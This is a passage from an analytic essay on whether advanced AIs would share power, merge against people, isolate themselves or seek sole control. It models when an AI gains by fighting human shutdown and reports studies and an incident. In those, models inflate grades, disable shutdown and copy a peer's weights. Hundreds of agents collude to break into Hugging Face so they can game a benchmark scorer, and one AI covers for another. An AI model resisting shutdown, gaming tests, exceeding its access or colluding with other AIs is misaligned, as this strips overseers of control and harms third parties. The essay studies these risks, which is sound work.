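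Much of the dispute is about whether a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction, and Naam says he would change his mind if he believed it could. His history is good evidence against giving a few people control of an obedient AI, but weaker evidence about AIs that pursue their own goals, because earlier technologies such as the printing press could not form alliances. His hope that AIs will check each other depends on their reporting what they find. In the AI 2027 scenario, the developer uses Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5, and Agent-4 covers for it. AI agents can already act together without permission, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

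Several companies could develop AI without racing each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would keep some of the balance Naam wants and give people more time to discover which AIs were misaligned before any of them could combine.

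### How people could lose their place

The danger in a world of many AIs is that they cooperate well with each other and leave people out. Robin Hanson compared preparing for a later era of powerful machines to choosing a country in which to retire. People would have few skills to offer, so they should want neighbours who respect property. They would be fairly safe if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) explains why this might fail. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that people rely on.

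People may not be able to rely on being a useful ally to one AI, because two AIs could do better by merging against them. Suppose two AIs each have 45% of the world's strength and people have 10%, so any two of the three have more than half. An AI that allies with people has perhaps a 55% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of everything, and it then has to share the winnings in proportion to strength. It can expect 0.55 × 0.8 × 45/55 = 0.36 of the original total. If the two AIs merge instead and are certain to defeat people, each gets half of what remains. Including people in the merger would leave each AI with 0.45, which is better for the AIs only if defeating people would destroy more than a tenth of everything. In this example, people's best protection is their ability to do damage, which they could easily lose as the AIs grew stronger.

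The AIs that people trust most might find it hardest to merge with other AIs. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't. Its partners would fear that people would later undo the bargain. In the follow-up to AI 2027, Elara-3 gets round this by taking the terms to the White House, which accepts them. People can make such an AI a credible partner only by giving up their power to revise the agreement.

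Even an aligned AI with a secure share might lose ground to AIs that spent nothing on people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection would favour AIs over people. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each could double them every year by reinvesting all its output. If one spends 1% of its yearly output on people, its resources grow by a factor of 1.99 a year instead of 2. After a century it is about 61% as large as its rival, and after a thousand years less than 1%. But an AI that spent a billionth of its output on people would be only about half a millionth smaller than its rival after a thousand years.

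The generous AI still grows in this example, so people are worse off only if its rival can take what it owns or is first to claim all the unused resources. An agreement that fixed each AI's territory would prevent both, and a merger would end both the competition and the danger of war between the AIs. But after a merger, people would be left with whatever share their allies had won by then, since they would have no rival AI to turn to. They therefore have most to gain from getting an AI they can trust into the negotiations before the others learn how to build a successor without it.

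## Isolation, and whether a capable mind needs or values others

An AI that could manage without others would not have to bargain with them. It might cut itself off from people and other AIs, whether or not it wanted to rule them. Whether isolation would benefit the AI depends on what it needs from others, how much of that it could supply itself, and whether it values them for their own sake. If it does, building more machines would not make up for losing them.

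### What isolation would protect and what it would cost

Isolation protects an AI, because nobody can hack it through messages it never receives or switch it off if they can't reach it. It is safer still if nobody suspects it exists. In a 2019 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the website Human Iterations, Gillis argues that an AI trying to take over the world would depend on secrecy, because other powers would use nuclear weapons against it if its plans leaked. But to hide, an AI has to know a good deal about who might be watching, and it would lose that knowledge if it ignored everyone. It could listen without answering, though others could then still attack it through the messages they sent.

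Isolation might also protect an AI's goals. Gillis has met young people, keen on rational argument, who did not want to hear good arguments because they believed that just one could give them completely different values. An AI with the same worry might refuse to talk to people or rival AIs, which would preserve its goals but prevent it from learning where the others were right.

| What the AI would lose | What it could use instead | What it would still lack |
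|---|---|---|
| Materials and parts | Its own mines and factories | High-precision parts, until its industry can make them |
| Labour | Robots and copies of itself | The energy and chips that these use up |
| Information | Its own sensors and experiments | Knowledge of what others have discovered or are planning |
| Correction of its errors | Experiments, and criticism from copies | A critic without the same blind spots |

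A superintelligence could probably replace the materials and labour that others supply in time, but Gillis doubts that a single mind could ever replace the information spread among many. He argues that a central planner can't work out what billions of complicated brains want, even with several orders of magnitude more computing power, and that "a superintelligent Stalin" would have the same trouble predicting resistance. This is a serious problem for an AI that wants to rule people, but much less so for one that has left them and doesn't care what they want, as long as they can't reach it.

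Error correction by other minds is harder to replace. Suppose each mind overlooks one mistake in ten. If three independently designed minds check the same work, all three will miss a particular mistake only one time in a thousand. Copies of one AI do not fail independently, because they share flaws. If those shared flaws cause half of the AI's oversights, 5% of all mistakes will get past any number of copies.

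Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that relying on one well-aligned AI leaves no redundancy and no independent check if its alignment is subtly wrong. They also cite evidence that current training methods produce models with very similar outputs, so an AI that trained a few new models in the usual way might add little variety.

Instead of copying itself, a powerful AI could deliberately build minds that differ from it. Minds with the same goals but other methods of reasoning could catch many of its mistakes about physics or engineering. Experiments would catch more, since a badly designed bridge falls down even if the AI and all its copies believe it is sound. But no experiment would reveal a mistake about what is worth wanting, and a mind different enough to notice one might want something else and become a rival. Still, an AI content with its goals would not think it was missing anything.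 It also would not need living people for an outside view of most questions, because it could take humanity's writings with it into isolation and would miss only what people thought of later.

### Leaving gradually

Potapov argues that what an AI would lose by turning on people depends on when it did so. If it still needed parts from Earth, it would lose its supplies, provoke countermeasures and have to use inferior substitutes. His AI therefore cooperates with people on Earth while it builds an independent industry elsewhere. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, so they can settle where people would struggle to live. On Mars they could get carbon, hydrogen and oxygen from carbon dioxide and water ice, and many other elements from the rock.

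Potapov builds on a model by Saklakov in which people may shut the AI down in any period with probability p. The AI can pay a one-time cost C to end that danger by force. In a simple version, each period of operation is worth r, and the AI discounts later periods by a factor γ. Staying under human control forever is then worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

while confrontation is worth r/(1 − γ) − C.

Suppose each year is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and people have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down each year. Freedom from shutdown is then worth 100 and permanent human control about 50, so the AI should fight if it would lose less than about 50 by fighting. Potapov argues that a peaceful route to independence makes fighting less attractive, but doesn't calculate the effect. The table shows its size, assuming the chance of shutdown stays at 1% a year until the AI is independent and then drops to zero.

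| Years until the AI is independent | Value of cooperating | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 |
| 30 | 77 | 23 |
| 10 | 91 | 9 |

The option of escape removes most of an AI's motive to fight if escaping takes ten years, but little of it if escaping takes a century. Potapov expects it to take several decades to a century, so the effect on an AI like this one might be modest. Perhaps more importantly, he also argues that the AI has the most to lose from fighting at the start, while it still depends on Earth for parts.

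People would also have to let the project go ahead. If they expected the AI to become dangerous once independent, they would have reason to shut it down early, as with any rising power. Potapov acknowledges that people might be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to show it wouldn't take over if it had the chance. He hopes people could use the years when the AI depends on them to improve oversight, and make its access to critical parts conditional on good conduct. But he also notes that distant robotic projects need looser supervision. People would therefore be giving the AI more freedom as their leverage over it weakened.

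### Whether withdrawal only postpones conflict

One objection is that an AI could return to Earth after becoming independent. Potapov replies that independence removes much of the reason for conflict, because the AI would no longer need Earth's industry or fear being switched off. He says its treatment of people would then depend on its alignment and on whether the two sides had anything to gain from cooperating.

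In the example, an independent AI that leaves people alone already has the full value of 100, so fighting to avoid shutdown would gain it nothing. But if taking Earth's resources made every later year 0.1% better, conquest would be worth 0.1 in total, and the AI should attempt it if it expected to lose less than that by fighting. A distant AI with a large industry might be able to attack with losses that small. The case for peace then depends on Earth adding very little to what the AI already owns, or on people being able to hurt it.

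A larger problem is that people could build another superintelligence after the first had left. If there were a 1% chance each year that they built one that destroyed the first AI, the first AI would be back to a value of about 50, even though nobody could switch it off any more. It would again have a strong reason to fight, and it might lose far less by fighting than when it depended on Earth.

The forum post on examples from nature makes a broader case for expecting AIs to leave people alone, sorting peaceful outcomes into three patterns.

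| Pattern | Example | What could end it for people |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism: each side benefits the other | People protect bees, which pollinate crops | The AI finds a cheaper substitute |
| Conflict avoidance: staying away is easier than fighting | Swimmers keep clear of jellyfish and don't try to wipe them out | Removing people becomes easier than avoiding them |
| Indifference: one side ignores the other | People pay no attention to most plankton | The AI's projects use up or damage what people need |

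Mutualism can survive even when one side could easily kill the other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. In some versions of this arrangement between AI and people, the AI would keep people as people keep cats, which might be comfortable for people but would leave the AI in sole control.

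The post's author accepts that an AI indifferent to people could still kill them. People are not hostile to most of the rainforest species they endanger. An AI that ignored people would be harmless if it spent its time mastering the board game Go, but not if it decided to reshape the Earth into a perfect sphere.

The main argument is that greater ability makes people no more likely to be destroyed, since it makes both avoiding and eliminating them easier. If it halved the drawbacks of each option, the choice between them would stay the same. But the drawbacks may not shrink at the same rate. Much of the difficulty of eliminating an opponent comes from the opponent's resistance, which weakens as the gap in strength grows. Avoiding people includes leaving them the resources they live on, and a more capable AI could do more with those resources, so it would give up more. As a protection for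 people, mutualism has the same limits as comparative advantage.

### An agent that changes the world it learned from

An AI can lose the benefit of other minds even while it works with them. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where an AI helps to read scans. Junior doctors learn from its annotations and come to see the same things in a scan that it does. Senior doctors get out of practice and stop catching the errors that the AI misses. The AI then learns from doctors who mostly confirm its suggestions, so it receives hardly any independent judgement.

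They call an AI "solipsistic" if its makers built it on three assumptions:

- *Exogeneity*: what happens in the world doesn't depend on how the AI behaves.
- *Stationarity*: the world will be the same in use as it was in training.
- *Singleton framing*: the AI is a lone optimiser, and other agents are objects to predict.

The last term is only loosely related to Bostrom's singleton, since an AI can have this outlook without any power at all.

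In a Markov decision process, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action is fixed. But once people and other AIs see how a system behaves and adjust to it, those probabilities depend on the system's policy. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between a system's results on past data and its results in use. They prove that, under certain conditions, training can become self-undermining, meaning that a change that improves results on past data worsens results in use.

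Suppose x, between 0 and 1, measures how hard a trading AI exploits a pattern in past prices. On past data, it earns 10x. In live trading, other traders react and cost it 8x², so it earns 10x − 8x². At first, exploiting the pattern harder raises earnings in both cases. Beyond x = 0.625, earnings on past data keep rising while live earnings fall. At x = 1, the developers would measure earnings of 10 on past data, but the AI would earn only 2 in live trading.

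Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could predict how people would react to it. There are no past data on how people respond to a system that has never existed. People who know an AI is predicting them may act differently, and the number of possible combinations of responses grows too fast to calculate. Their main example is financial markets, where decades of better models have not made long-range prediction reliable. These are good reasons to think an AI could not foresee everything, but they are weaker if it only has to predict its opponents better than they predict it, as the best traders do.

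Another reply is that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs. Competition can favour cooperation, but mainly where the same partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish cheats. AI systems often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries, and their makers can retrain them or deploy them under a different name.

Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AIs against people and programs that learn and respond, though they acknowledge that no current method meets all their requirements for such tests. They would also include institutions in the design, such as reputation systems and rules that change as the participants adapt. They want AIs to leave people with enough skill and information to make real decisions.

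Trivedi and colleagues describe both a limit on capability and a danger. The trading AI earns less than its developers expect, and everyone else may be left with a worse market. A superintelligent AI would be more dangerous, because it might be able to stop the other traders from reacting and so earn the full 10 its developers expected. The reactions that make a solipsistic AI perform badly therefore give it a reason to control the agents who react. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that people resist arrangements they consider illegitimate until those arrangements fail, but this restrains an AI only while resistance can still hurt it. An AI mining asteroids alone in space would have less of a problem, because asteroids don't react to being mined.

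### Whether care comes with intelligence

All these calculations assume that the AI values other agents only for what they do to it or for it. An AI that valued them for their own sake would lose something if they died or were absent, even if it needed nothing from them. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank depends on such values.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect a capable mind to value others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter, so its makers have to put them in. The idea goes back to David Hume, who thought that reason serves whatever ends a person already has. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts this with the hope of the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer that the ability to reason might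 lead to moral insight.

A superintelligence would certainly think about its goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) separates thinking about instrumental goals, which any good planner has to do, from thinking about final ones. It is harder to say whether an AI that examined its final goal would change it. The AI would need a standard to judge the change by, and the obvious candidate is the goal it already has. For example, an AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would probably judge becoming kind to be a mistake.

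Other agents can give an AI a reason to change its goals, for example so that they will trust its promises. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. Under the strong thesis, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak thesis requires only that almost every such pair be possible in some environment. Their counterexamples count only against the strong thesis, because they depend on how others treat the AI. An isolated AI would face no such pressure, so a strange goal may be most likely to last in isolation.

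Gillis objects to the thesis on different grounds, arguing that a mind good enough at science to be dangerous must be able to replace its whole picture of the world, and that such a mind can't protect its values from the change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the underlying problem. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, in which case the agent can't plan until it redefines the goal.

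An AI might have the goal of keeping as many people alive as possible, and a model of the world in which every person has exactly one body. It then learns that it can copy a mind into a computer. Two copies of one person might count as one person or two, and a stored copy that isn't running might count as alive or dead. The goal doesn't settle either question, because the old model didn't include copied minds.

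According to Gillis, people get through such changes because their values are fuzzy. They try out several new versions of a value, sometimes at once, and hold their sense of self loosely. This lets instrumental values turn into final ones. He expects the minds best at understanding the world to be the most willing to rethink what they want, so the structure of the world influences which values they end up with. He also thinks that empathy can spread like a virus, because a superintelligence would have to build richer models of people to understand them, and this would slightly change its own values.

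The argument gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep exactly the goal it started with, but much weaker reason to expect it to be kind. De Blanc proposes looking for a well-defined way to translate an old goal into a new model of the world, and an AI with such a method could keep its goal nearly intact. Many goals would hardly need translating, since even a revolution in physics would barely change what counts as a paperclip. Understanding people also does not always lead to caring about them. Successful swindlers, for example, understand their victims well. And if instrumental values can become final ones, power is an obvious candidate. Gillis himself warns that people who use control as a means come to want it for its own sake. He also allows that the values of much smarter minds are an open question.

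*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a biological case against orthogonality, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth. This is a better reason to expect an AI to preserve itself than to care about others. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suggests in a newspaper column that very high intelligence might favour kindness, partly because the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. He adds that nobody knows, since nobody has observed intelligence on that scale. The people he describes also have human bodies and upbringings, so their kindness is weak evidence about a mind with neither.

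### Whether people could train an AI to care

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, does not expect care to appear by itself, so he wants developers to build in something like a mother's care for her baby. A mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Egan (2025) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton thinks attempts to keep a smarter AI submissive will fail, because the AI will find ways round them. He also expects any intelligent AI agent to want to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore accepts instrumental convergence and tries to change the final goal behind it.

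An AI that could edit its own code might delete this care. Hinton said at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that it should not want to (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

This is the usual argument that agents protect their final goals, applied to a goal that people would like. It doesn't fit well with Gillis's hope, because Hinton needs an AI's values to stay fixed once they are in place, while Gillis needs them to improve. If a mind that revises its picture of the world can't shield its values from revision, its care for people could change too, and it might come to care about something else instead. Someone who expects an AI both to grow kind by itself and to keep any kindness it gets from training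 has to explain why its values could become kinder but not less kind.

Nobody knows how to do what Hinton proposes. In 2025 he said it wasn't clear to him how it could work technically, and at a later talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he called it "the best I can do here, so far". Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could care about people as readily as about paperclips, but the hard part is getting that goal into the AI and checking that it is there. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI notices that it is being tested and behaves better until the test ends. Trivedi and colleagues have the same worry about training for cooperation, because a capable model can learn to appear cooperative.

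Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity From Evil AI*, objects to Hinton's comparison with mothers on the grounds that an inborn maternal instinct is itself doubtful. Many women do not bond with their babies at once, and research finds that the attachment often develops over time. This counts against Hinton's appeal to instinct, but it might slightly help his proposal, since an attachment that people learn from experience sounds more like something a machine could learn. Human parents, though, start with a body and brain that prepare them for this attachment, which an AI lacks.

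Even an AI successfully trained to care about people might take total control of them for their own good, much as a mother decides where her baby lives and what it eats. Unlike babies, people might never outgrow a superintelligence's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects Hinton's framing because she thinks AI should preserve human dignity and agency. But Hinton has a reason to want caring AIs to be powerful, since he believes only they could protect people from uncaring ones.

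Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AIs than try to instil human values in AIs. Such a relationship would give people more say than a baby has with its mother. But if each side stays only for what the other contributes, the relationship lasts only while people have something to contribute. A mother cares for her baby without expecting anything in return, so an AI that really cared for people this way would still look after them once it no longer needed them.

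## How present AI systems treat other agents

Researchers can observe how today's AI systems interact, but not yet whether a superintelligence would rule other agents or cooperate with them. Since July 2026, they have also had records of a real attack that hundreds of AI agents carried out together. Most of this evidence concerns large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can now operate computers as agents.

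### A shared lake and a chain of gifts

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, gives five AI agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, then learns what the others caught and can talk to them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake always refills. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Each agent then ends up with 32 tons, when taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120.

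Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, but most models never did, and several always used everything up in the first month. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%. Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models could not work out the long-term effects of their choices, so the overuse is better evidence of poor foresight than of greed.

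In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The number of surviving runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, a difference that could easily be chance, but the catches also became much less equal. In one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

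*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five agents in an ordinary GovSim run use the same model. When the agents cooperate, they are therefore cooperating with copies of themselves, and nobody outside the group loses anything. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a later paper on GovSim, is about whether agents will change their own rules or sacrifice themselves when the resource is failing.

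In the donor game, one agent decides how much to give to another, and the gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The receiver may never be able to give anything back, so giving benefits the giver only if third parties reward agents with a record of generosity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran this game over ten generations. The better-off half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors.

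Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and earned more. Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents became less generous, although GPT-4o was the model that looked after the lake best. GPT-4o's two results are compatible, because a selfish agent with enough foresight would also avoid overfishing, at least if it expected the others to do so.

Success may not have driven these changes. If a model tends to make each new strategy slightly more generous, generosity would grow regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out this weakness, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to separate the effect of success from the model's tendency. The agents in that experiment also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

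### Rivals in games and crises

Copies of one model may cooperate easily, but a 2025 tournament tested different models against each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran it with Baptiste Alloui-Cros and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the results. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, to their own great disadvantage, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to whichever opponent it faced.

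In his newer study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

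The models bluffed, and threats led to escalation more often than compliance. Models launched all-out nuclear attacks, but rarely. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Conflict sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they announced.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that AIs would fail to find the settlements Fearon argues exist. Every game ended with a winner, so a player trying to win had little reason to compromise. The models were also acting as national leaders, and their training text presumably contains a lot of Cold War brinkmanship. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

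His own results show the same sensitivity. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won 75% of those with one. Claude won every game without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. Each figure is based on four to eight games, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, it is hard to tell from these results whether GPT-5.2 is cautious or aggressive.

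### Helping another AI at people's expense

Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as price-fixing does. Suppose two AI sellers make a product for $6 a unit. Competition holds the price at $7, and each sells 50 units and earns $50. If they agree to charge $10 and still sell 40 units each, each earns $160. This is cooperation, since both do much better, but the remaining buyers pay $240 more in total and some former buyers go without. Researchers who measured only the sellers' earnings would count it as a success.

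Vallinder and Hughes end their paper by asking how to build agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against human laws and interests.

A research team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested whether one AI model would act to protect another without being asked, which the team calls *peer preservation*. In the experiments, a model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and either grades another model's work or manages the files that contain the other model's weights. If the first model does its job properly, the company will shut the other one down. The first model also reads documents about its past dealings with the other.

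*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model, at rates of up to 99%. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown process or copied its weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they expected people to be watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had got on well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a model's weights in up to 97%. The models also protected peers with a record of being uncooperative, but less often.

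Claude Haiku 4.5 instead mostly refused openly to do the work, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. It still put the other model ahead of its instructions, but the people in charge would have known about the refusal and could have given the job to someone else.

In these tests the models cooperated with another AI against the interests of their users, who would have received false grades and lost control over which systems were running. That matters for Naam's hope that AIs will check each other, because a model that protects its peers won't check them reliably. The models were also more likely to protect themselves when their context mentioned a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with such a mention and in 1% without one.

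The cause of this behavior is unclear, as Song says. Her team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, a lesson about avoiding harm that the models apply too widely, and a real motive to preserve other AIs. Prompts that emphasize the importance of the model's goal seem a less likely cause. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves mostly disappeared without such emphasis, but Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained none.

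The team had not yet tested whether models would also cheat to save a human employee from dismissal. If they would, the behaviour is a general reluctance to see a colleague harmed, which is a problem for employers but not a sign that AIs side with each other. It would be much more worrying if models protected only other AIs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence from outside a planned experiment is the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. The benchmark's designers estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents came across traces of other agents.

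METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of an attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained private data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

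METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how their work was scored and how to fool the scoring. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated judge would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never switched on such a judge, and the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

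METR had AI systems read what 100 agents wrote in their reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
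| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it was working on | 25 |
| To help its peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

This looks a lot like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and two thirds of them also sought access and credentials that might be useful. A reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested much the same explanation, that if a system is trying very hard to finish its task, it may help to communicate, hide information and influence whoever evaluates it. One of the investigators had called the incident "a major warning shot" on that blog.

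When one agent discovered the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The agents adopted names, answered each other's questions and divided up the work. One became the main organiser of the early projects, although it told itself to build a way to delegate, "not own everything". Its share of assignments fell from perhaps 20% at first to about 5% by the day of the attack, as other organisers became more active. Agents could also veto a plan or ask the others to hold off.

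Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Organisers recruited agents that had little time left, or that expected to fail anyway because they had already seen an answer, and sometimes pressured them. One agent that had tried to delay wrote that its gut said no but "fairness says go". Agents rarely traded directly by helping another in return for the same help. METR noticed no free riding, where agents live off the others' work while doing nothing for the group.

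The agents also had trouble working together. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another had asked the others to leave its work alone, found that someone had changed it anyway, and suspected a reckless or malicious peer. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. They signed only 429 messages, fewer than one in a hundred, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

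Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset, asked the board for permission and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as manipulative. A third argued "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person or telling anyone outside the group what was happening, but none of them did so.

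The agents cooperated with each other on a large scale, at the expense of Hugging Face and of OpenAI, whose test they were trying to defeat. Nobody had planned this, and it seems to have required no wish to harm anyone. It is also some evidence against the idea that AIs will naturally keep to themselves, since OpenAI had isolated these agents and many of them went to great lengths to stay in contact once they found each other. But contact was useful to them because their task was impossible, so this case doesn't show how they would treat agents they did not need.

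### What else could explain these results

How a model treats others depends heavily on the role it is given. Piatti and colleagues got GPT-4o to act as both the restrained fishermen and the greedy newcomer by changing its instructions. The names in a prompt could also matter. The peer-preservation tests use a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is also the name of the American developer in AI 2027, where AIs scheme against people and one covers for another. A model trained on that scenario might be continuing a familiar story.

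The Hugging Face agents had no such script, and their instructions said to use only the intended flaw. But they may have mistaken messages from other agents for instructions. A researcher also told METR's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, the attack might show a trained habit appearing where nobody wanted it, rather than sympathy for other agents that arose without training. METR did not investigate the training.

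Models may also suspect that they are being tested, and then behave better than usual, as Hinton fears, or play along with an obviously dramatic plot. Song's team tried to make its tests more realistic by running some of them in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's weights. The Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test, since they spent days trying to cheat on it, but they still attacked a real company.

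Shared training is a more serious problem for generalising. Each GovSim and donor-game group consisted of copies of a single model. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. METR observed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks, an advantage that two AIs from rival companies would not have.

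It also means that 700 agents joining the attack is closer to one observation of one model than the number suggests, because if a model tends to join in, its copies will mostly share that tendency. The 700 also don't represent all the agents OpenAI was running. METR studied agents that had used the message board, a small part of the tens of thousands in the test, and many of the others may never have found the board.

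METR acknowledges another problem with its evidence. The records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have described them too favorably. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but METR can't rule that out.

Above all, no agent in this work had a real chance of total control. The agents could only win a game, preserve a lake or pass a test. Even an AI with unlimited ambitions would often behave well in such a position, because a small secure share is worth more to it than a nearly hopeless attempt at takeover. It would then act just like an AI that was happy to share. The boldest predictions of AI takeover concern AIs that are close to absolute power, and none of these experiments comes near that situation.

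### Looking for a drive to sole control

Evidence that an AI has a drive to sole control would have to show it choosing sole control when it could have shared control. The table lists some behaviour that would count as evidence, along with innocent explanations an experimenter would have to rule out.

| What the AI does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Accepts a smaller payoff in order to be in sole charge | It distrusts its partner, or its role rewards winning |
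| Keeps access or resources after finishing its task | It expects more tasks, or has no habit of giving things back |
| Shuts out agents that neither compete with it nor threaten it | It has misjudged them |
| Turns on its allies once it no longer needs them | Its instructions have changed |

A simple test could offer a model a choice between half of a pool worth 100, shared under rules its partner can't break, and sole control of a pool worth 45. A model that only maximizes resources would take the half share, worth 50. If a model repeatedly chose the 45, giving up 5 to be in charge, that would suggest a preference for control itself.

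The usual argument, though, is that AIs would want control as a means to other goals. An experimenter could test for this by offering a model a choice between a guaranteed quarter of the pool and a gamble on all of it, and varying the odds. A model that refuses the gamble at a 40% chance of winning but takes it at 60% would fit the square-root AI described earlier, and one that switches at about 25% would be close to the linear AI. Repeating the test with larger stakes, different partners and no assigned role would show whether the model's choices were specific to the original scenario.

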